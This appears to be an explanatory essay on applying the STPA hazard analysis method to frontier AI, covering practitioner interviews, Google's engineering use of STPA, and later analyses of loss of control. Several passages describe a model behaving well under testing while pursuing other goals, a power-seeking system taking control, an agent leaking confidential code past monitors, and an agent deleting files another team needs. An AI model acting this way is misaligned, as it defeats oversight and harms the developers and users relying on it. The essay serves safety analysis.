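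The study of practitioner interviews that preceded the text-to-image study appeared at a human-computer interaction conference, also in 2023. The NeurIPS workshop paper had the audience closest to that of AI safety research. People at Google Research knew the method, since they took part in the text-to-image study, but they did not apply it to a Google product.

The researchers who worked on social harms were a small, connected group. Jatho and colleagues took their starting list of harms from a taxonomy by Shelby, who co-wrote the text-to-image study. Two researchers from that study later developed PHASE with Dobbe. Because of these connections, their papers are weaker evidence of wide adoption than the same number from unrelated teams.

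The method was spreading within safety engineering. Nearly half of the papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues date from 2021 and 2022, when Hendrycks and colleagues published their agenda and Khlaaf and colleagues published their analysis. But none of the surveyed papers analyzes a general-purpose AI model.

Citation counts also suggest a small readership. In mid-2026, three years after both papers appeared, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 30 citations for the interviews on whether practitioners could use safety engineering methods and 6 for the text-to-image study that applied them. The true numbers are probably higher, because Crossref misses many preprints and all forum posts, both common in AI safety. Citation counts also treat a passing mention the same as a full analysis. The 2021 agenda cites Leveson's book only once, on the timing of safety decisions, but that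 citation would count as much as an STPA that followed the book throughout.

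## Why frontier models were seldom analysed this way

The most direct evidence of what AI practitioners thought of STPA comes from interviews. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The participants assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering.

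Most interviews lasted about an hour and began with how the participants already handled risks. The interviewer then took about five minutes to introduce each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for ten minutes. Participants liked the structure of both methods, since their own practice was largely improvised. One analyst said that STPA provided "a really sound structure" for ethical analysis. They also had doubts:

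- They didn't see how either method would work for a model with no defined use or with many uses, such as a large language model.
- They found it hard to draw a control structure for a model, or to decide where the diagram of a larger system should end.
- Many already knew something like FMEA, but parts of STPA were foreign to them. One product manager thought that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use such methods.
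- Companies reward product teams for launches and research teams for papers, so work that delays either has few supporters.

These are first impressions after a five-minute introduction, which is long enough for people to say what puts them off a method, but not whether it would find hazards in their product. They may also be polite about a method the interviewer has just presented. Participants ran out of time before they could properly discuss loss scenarios, the step that gave analysts of vehicle perception the most trouble.

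In March 2022, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic reported on eight half-hour interviews in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Their participants were more mixed, and included the safety lead of a self-driving car company, several consultants and a professor. Only one described a formal hazard analysis that their company tracked, and it was hard to keep the analysis up to date with the pace of development. One consultant's client struggled to train staff in STPA. Another participant tried a new hazard analysis method at a company that valued the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule.

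Neither study was designed to recruit alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue what their developers intend, and neither examined why no one had done an STPA of frontier models. The interviews suggest explanations, but these need checking against other evidence.

### Many uses and no separate parts

A language model can draft a contract, write code or advise a patient, so setting the boundary of the analysis is at least as hard as it was for a text-to-image model. The researchers analysed a single example of how people use the text-to-image model, a filmmaker's storyboard.

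A language model would need many such analyses, one for each use examined. At 12 hours each, 100 analyses would take one person about 30 weeks. A large AI company could easily staff this work, but choosing which 100 uses to analyse is harder.

However, some serious risks arise where the use is well known. AI companies, for example, have their own models write code and run experiments, and an analyst can draw a boundary around that work. The lack of a fixed use explains why analysts could not apply STPA to a language model in general, but it is a poor reason for not analysing a particular deployment.

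The other technical obstacle is that a network doesn't divide into controllers, though in an STPA the whole model can be a single box, as the learned component was in the vehicle papers. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that the functions of a large model are so spread out that "the boundaries are not there anymore", but the scientist was talking about FMEA, which starts from a list of functions.

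Participants suggested two diagrams that don't require looking inside the neural network, one of the company's internal processes and one of people using the product. One manager thought a control structure would help by limiting where to look for risks.

Another participant, a research scientist, said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. Several teams may each know their own part, and someone has to persuade them all to spend time on a diagram. This organizational problem may be more important, and it would remain even if researchers fully understood the network.

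### Cost, culture and Google's software services

Both interview studies give evidence that cost and culture hindered hazard analysis. One company in Martelaro and colleagues' study knew of specialist software for the work but wouldn't pay for it, so its team used spreadsheets. A designer on another team was usually left out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

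The best counter-evidence comes from Google, where the site reliability engineers who keep its online services running have adopted STAMP. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, reports that Google used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks, and together they uncovered hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage.

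An outage in 2021 illustrates the method. A program monitored how much computing capacity each service used and reduced the quota of any service that seemed to have too much. It received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody was notified, and the reduction caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how it adjusted quotas but less to the information it received.

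The Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes a smaller case, a program designed to add road closures to Google Maps. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add whatever had changed. If adding a closure failed, the next comparison would show no difference, and the closure would never reach the map. In STPA's terms, the program's process model was wrong because it treated the previous list as the current state of the map.

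Reviewers had already approved the design when five engineers used STPA to find this flaw and six others. Finding and repairing all seven took about 27 hours of work, or less than four hours per flaw. The repairs took little work because the team only had to rewrite a design document.

These accounts weaken the claim that STPA is impractical for a fast-moving software company. They also show that culture was an obstacle, though not a permanent one. Klein, one of the engineers in the podcast, disliked the method at first but later became an advocate. Snover, the other, says the original version doesn't really work for commercial software. Google's engineers usually stop about a fifth of the way through an analysis because they have already found so much. They rarely have enough data to estimate probabilities, so they prioritise scenarios by how many ways each can occur and how much it would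 cost to prevent. In March 2026, Klein and a colleague led a practice session on software outages at MIT's STAMP workshop with John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook.

The accounts of STPA at Google come from people who promote the method, and they don't compare it with another method on the same system. The flaws they describe were in software and designs that engineers could read and correct. An outage costs Google money straight away, which gives managers a reason to pay for prevention, whereas harm from a frontier model may come later or fall on other people. Google also develops frontier models, so at least one leading company had people who knew how to do an STPA, but the examples its engineers have published are about infrastructure and maps.

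### Regulators and measurable thresholds

Martelaro and colleagues found in interviews that it was mainly teams in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance, that did formal hazard analysis, and that teams elsewhere often left it out. Some organizations had a reason to avoid it, because knowing about a hazard could make them culpable. An STPA adds to this worry because it produces a numbered list of ways the product could hurt someone. Rismani and colleagues add that medical device makers and carmakers adopted safety engineering along with changes in regulation.

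Developers of general-purpose models were under much less of this pressure in 2022. Governments have since begun to ask for risk assessments. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. It also describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to evaluating and mitigating systemic risks. But Carlucci and colleagues write that general-purpose AI has no established risk management standard yet. A company may have to assess its risks without having to use a particular method of hazard analysis.

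Google's engineers adopted STPA to prevent failures in their own services, and they don't mention any regulator asking for it. A company can therefore adopt the method without outside pressure if it expects to benefit. Regulation would matter most for losses that fall mainly on people outside the company.

Companies have also tended to organize their safety frameworks around thresholds, promising to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. These rules are attractive because a test result can trigger them and outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise. STPA doesn't produce a score that could be used as a trigger in this way.

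In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do a wide variety of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They strongly recommended three, two of which estimate the likelihood of risks or rank them, and placed STPA in the lowest of their three categories, "encouraged". They advised companies to begin with bow tie analysis, a simpler method that diagrams an event's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards in between.

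Their main objection to STPA, however, was its complexity, not its lack of numbers. They also noted that experts still disagree about how much it adds to established techniques. Their review lists work from 2017 that applied fault trees to a takeover by a superintelligent system, so some researchers had used safety engineering for extreme AI risks long before, though with a method that suits probabilities.

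These risks are hard to quantify. Carlucci and colleagues considered modelling the probability of loss of control but decided against it. There is no agreed way to divide the path to such an event into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply reliable estimates.

Someone also has to act on a threshold. If a company promises tighter security when a model solves more than 30 of 50 hacking tasks, an STPA analyst would ask who runs the test, who receives the result and who can delay the release. One unsafe control action would be managers releasing the model before the test results arrive. The wish for measurable thresholds helps explain what companies worked on first, but STPA could have made those thresholds more dependable.

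### What a model has learned to pursue

Many alignment researchers would say all these explanations miss the main point. Koessler and Schuett cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell for the concern that a highly capable, power-seeking system might eventually take control from people. If the main hazard is what a model has learned to pursue, the most important work is on the model itself.

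The argument begins with the feedback that every controller needs. A brake behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is inspecting it, but a capable model may learn what its testers want to see and behave that way during tests while pursuing something else at other times. The control structure would still show an arrow from the model to its testers, but the feedback it represents would be much less informative than it appears.

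An analyst could list "the model pursues a goal its developers did not intend" as a cause, but it would apply to almost every unsafe control action. The obvious constraint, that the model must pursue the intended goal, has no reliable test. After many hours of work, the analyst would have restated the problem that alignment researchers were already trying to solve.

Safeguards around the model may not be enough either. Their designers have to anticipate every route to a loss, because a system looking for a way around them needs only one. A more capable system is more likely to find a route that the analysts overlooked. On this view, work on control structures takes time away from the only kind of work that could still protect people as models improve.

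Supporters of STPA concede part of this. Koessler and Schuett call the method "probably most helpful for controlling AI systems, not aligning them". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their framework does not try to address alignment, and they consider it an open question whether it could apply to AGI.

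A system safety engineer can accept most of the argument and still object to its conclusion. Companies release models before anyone has solved alignment, so they must decide with incomplete evidence. People choose the training objective and the tests, interpret the results and approve the release. These are all control actions, and the model is the controlled process. If an alignment researcher finds a warning sign a week before a launch, the discovery can protect people only if it reaches someone who can delay the launch.

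A model with the intended goals could also contribute to an accident. Suppose one team asks an agent to free up storage, and it deletes old files that another team still needs. The agent did what its users wanted, but it had no way to find out who else relied on the files. Better alignment might make the agent more cautious, but the missing information is a flaw in the control structure.

The engineer's reply shows that alignment work needs a sound organization around it, but not that STPA can uncover a model's goals or that people can keep control of a system much more capable than they are. An alignment researcher in 2022 could therefore reasonably have left STPA to others.

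The argument therefore plausibly explains why the method is absent from alignment research, although the evidence is indirect because neither interview study sought out alignment researchers. It is a weaker explanation for AI companies, which must also decide on security, monitoring and release.

### An STPA of a research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, from June 2025, lets readers check these explanations against an actual analysis. Simon Mylius wrote it during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and Schuett also worked on their review. In its scenario, an AI company uses a language model agent to write code and run experiments. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the company wants to prevent it from sending confidential code to outsiders. The safeguards include automated monitoring, human review and the power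 to stop the deployment.

Mylius took the scenario from a sketch of a safety case by Korbak and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The sketch belongs to the field of AI control, which studies safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model tries to cause it. "Control" has a broader meaning in STPA.

| Part of the analysis | What Mylius covered |
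|---|---|
| Boundary | The AI company during deployment, with the internet outside |
| Losses | Six, all of them losses to the company; the analysis follows the loss of intellectual property |
| Hazards | 18, of which the paper prints four and follows one: the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders |
| Control structure | 14 listed elements, including people, teams, AI models, software and the internet |
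| Unsafe control actions | 15 printed, covering four control actions |
| Loss scenarios | Four, one for each unsafe control action selected |

The control actions are numbered up to at least 24, so readers can see only a small part of the third step. Mylius chose the four unsafe control actions to illustrate a range of causes, and doesn't claim they are the most important.

The analysis identified causes in the company's organization as well as technical ones. Some concern the authority to stop the agent, and lead to the constraint that *the people responsible for security must be able to stop the deployment without the approval of research managers*. Others concern feedback, and suggest that a controller should receive confirmation that a safety command has taken effect. A company could check both requirements in an exercise before it relies on the agent.

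These additions are useful, but they are weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius points out that Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. No second team analysed the scenario independently.

The hazard is also too narrow by Leveson and Thomas's standards, because it describes what one component does. "Confidential code is outside the company's control" would describe a state of the whole system, and would lead analysts to consider leaks that don't involve the agent. The choice of losses is narrow too, and Mylius notes that a full analysis might include harm to others, such as damage to national security.

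The two technical obstacles from the interviews turned out to be manageable. Choosing a single deployment gave the model a fixed use, and drawing the agent as one box let analysts study the people and software around it without dividing up the network. Thresholds were not an obstacle either. Mylius lists capability thresholds among 14 parts of AI safety governance that could use the results of an STPA. For example, if a safeguard depends on a model being unable to do something, the analysis identifies that ability as one the company needs to test for.

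One person carried out the analysis in Mylius's study, but Mylius didn't report how many hours it took. A real company would also have to interview several teams to draw an accurate diagram. For comparison, Mylius cites an earlier pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Correcting the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

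The alignment objection still partly holds. The analysis assumes that the agent may be untrustworthy and doesn't cover why it would be or how to change it, so a company can do this work whether or not alignment researchers succeed. But the safeguards rely on people and less capable models to judge the agent's work, and an STPA can't determine how long they will be able to do so as agents improve.

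On this evidence, the technical obstacles to analysing frontier models this way were smaller than practitioners feared in 2022, since one person who knew the method could do part of the analysis from public documents. The delay was probably due more to a lack of outside demand and of people who knew the method.

### Company frameworks and later analyses

In 2025, Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and found no systematic method for identifying hazards. Some companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts. Companies may do more than they publish, so Mylius recommended that they state in their frameworks which method they use, to let outsiders judge how likely a company is to have missed a hazard.

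Researchers had become more interested by then. Heidy Khlaaf, who led OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, proposed in 2023 that developers use STPA to study how interactions between subsystems affect safety. In 2025, Elif Ayvali described applying STPA to the AI development process.

"Loss of control" became a common subject for such work, and it suits STAMP well. Barrett and colleagues quote two official definitions. The EU's code of practice defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Neither definition specifies who should have been in control or what information they needed. An analyst has to decide both when drawing a control structure.

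Barrett and colleagues developed a set of prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes in each part of a control loop. They tried the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. So far the prompts cover a simple loop in operation. They don't fully cover systems that have several AI agents, modify their own training, or lack a single controller. Those gaps include some of the cases that most worry AI safety researchers.

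Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, address the more immediate risk that an agent with access to a company's databases and other software could leak sensitive data or overwrite important records. They propose using STPA to find such hazards in the agent's work and derive safety requirements. Engineers then turn these into precise rules about where data may go and the order in which the agent may use its tools.

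Such a rule might be that the agent must not send customer records outside the company. Software can enforce this even if nobody can explain why the model tried to send a record. But this approach only works for actions that software can recognize. A program can check where a file is going much more easily than whether the advice in it is dangerous.

Carlucci and colleagues presented the broadest of these analyses at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They studied a generic frontier company that uses a coding agent, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. They combined STPA with FRAM and with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in the description of a planned system. For the STECA, the description consisted of companies' published safety frameworks, other company documents and existing laws.

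They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. It was fairly detailed on monitoring and access to systems, but much less so on who makes the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named person or body to carry them out. These included reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict a deployment. One named controller could expand a deployment, but none had stated authority to reduce it.

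Testing the model would not have revealed these gaps. Carlucci and colleagues note that the gaps are in public documents, and that a company may have assigned the responsibilities without announcing it. Outsiders can still use the finding to ask each company who has the authority to restrict a deployment.

One of their eight hazards also shows how capability tests and STPA can work together. The hazard is that a company's safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of its deployed model. Unlike the hazard in the 2025 analysis, this is a state of the whole system. The company can only detect it with up-to-date tests, so the tests become feedback in the control structure. The analyst can then ask whether the results arrive soon enough and whether the person who receives them can strengthen the safeguards.

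Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the company's point of view and leave harm to society to the analysis of a higher-level system. This keeps the diagram manageable but leaves out the catastrophic losses that concern AI safety researchers most. To cover those losses, an analyst would need to add at least the regulators and others who can constrain the company. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

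The new analyses come from a fairly small group of researchers. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers on loss of control, and Barrett and colleagues thank Mylius for advice. All three teams worked without a frontier company's internal operating data, which Carlucci and colleagues say a definitive risk assessment would need.
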